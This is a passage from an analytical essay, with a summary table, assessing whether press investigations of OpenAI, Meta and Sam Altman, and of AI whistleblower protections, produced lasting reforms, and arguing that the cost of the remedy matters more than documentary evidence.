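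The problems in these two reports and the New Yorker's were expensive to fix, and no reform is visible. The problems with the exit agreements, Tumbler Ridge and Meta's rules were cheap to fix, and each was followed by at least some reform. If three of the six had changed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three cheap ones is 1 in 20. But these six are famous stories, not a random sample, and a search for forgotten ones might turn up cheap problems that companies never fixed.

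Whether reporting leads to change seems to depend less on documents than on how much people would have to give up to fix the problem. The New Yorker had hundreds of pages of documents, and Altman kept his job. The Journal's Tumbler Ridge story relied largely on people who described a debate, and OpenAI responded within a week. Documents mainly stop a company from disputing the facts, and someone still has to be willing to accept the remedy. Meta, for example, disputed the Journal's tests but could not dispute its own rulebook.

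The effect of reporting also depends on who has the power to act. Executives can change a company's paperwork themselves, and they usually want the bad publicity to end. Only directors can dismiss a chief executive, and a federal law needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. The whistleblower bill's slow progress may therefore have more to do with Congress than with the quality of the reporting.

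**Other labs.** One change seems to have spread to Anthropic, which says it began removing its own non-disparagement terms on 1 June 2024, fifteen days after Vox's article about OpenAI. Anthropic has not said the article was the reason, but the timing makes it likely. If so, an investigation of OpenAI also helped employees at a lab that reporters had not examined, which makes the concentration of reporting on OpenAI somewhat less worrying.

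Other cases show less sign of this. Four weeks after Reuters's story on Meta, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. But parents had recently sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, which would have been reason enough for the agency to look beyond Meta. OpenAI's promises after Tumbler Ridge covered only OpenAI, and nobody seems to have established whether its competitors changed their rules on when to call the police.

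| Case | What changed | How soon | Would it have happened anyway? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (Vox, May 2024) | OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism and released most former staff | 6 days | Perhaps a later, quieter change, without the release | Apparently |
| Tumbler Ridge (The Wall Street Journal, February 2026) | OpenAI promised more police referrals; Altman apologised | 6 days for the promises, about 9 weeks for the apology | Some change was likely after so serious an attack | Disputed |
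| Meta's chatbot rules (Reuters, August 2025) | Meta deleted the passages on romantic talk with children | Before publication | Probably not so soon; the rule had outlasted an earlier exposé | Unknown; Meta did not share the new rules |
| Altman's conduct (The New Yorker, April 2026) | Nothing visible | – | – | Altman was still in post in late November 2026 |
| GPT-4o's safety testing (The Washington Post, July 2024) | No sign of longer tests | – | – | Some testers had less time by April 2025 |
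| Complaint to the SEC (July 2024) | No public result | – | – | – |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senators introduced it | 12 months after the Vox article | Quite possibly; Grassley had a long record on the subject | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Some safety staff gained protection | 16 months after the Vox article | Probably in some form; an earlier bill had similar terms | In force since January 2026 |
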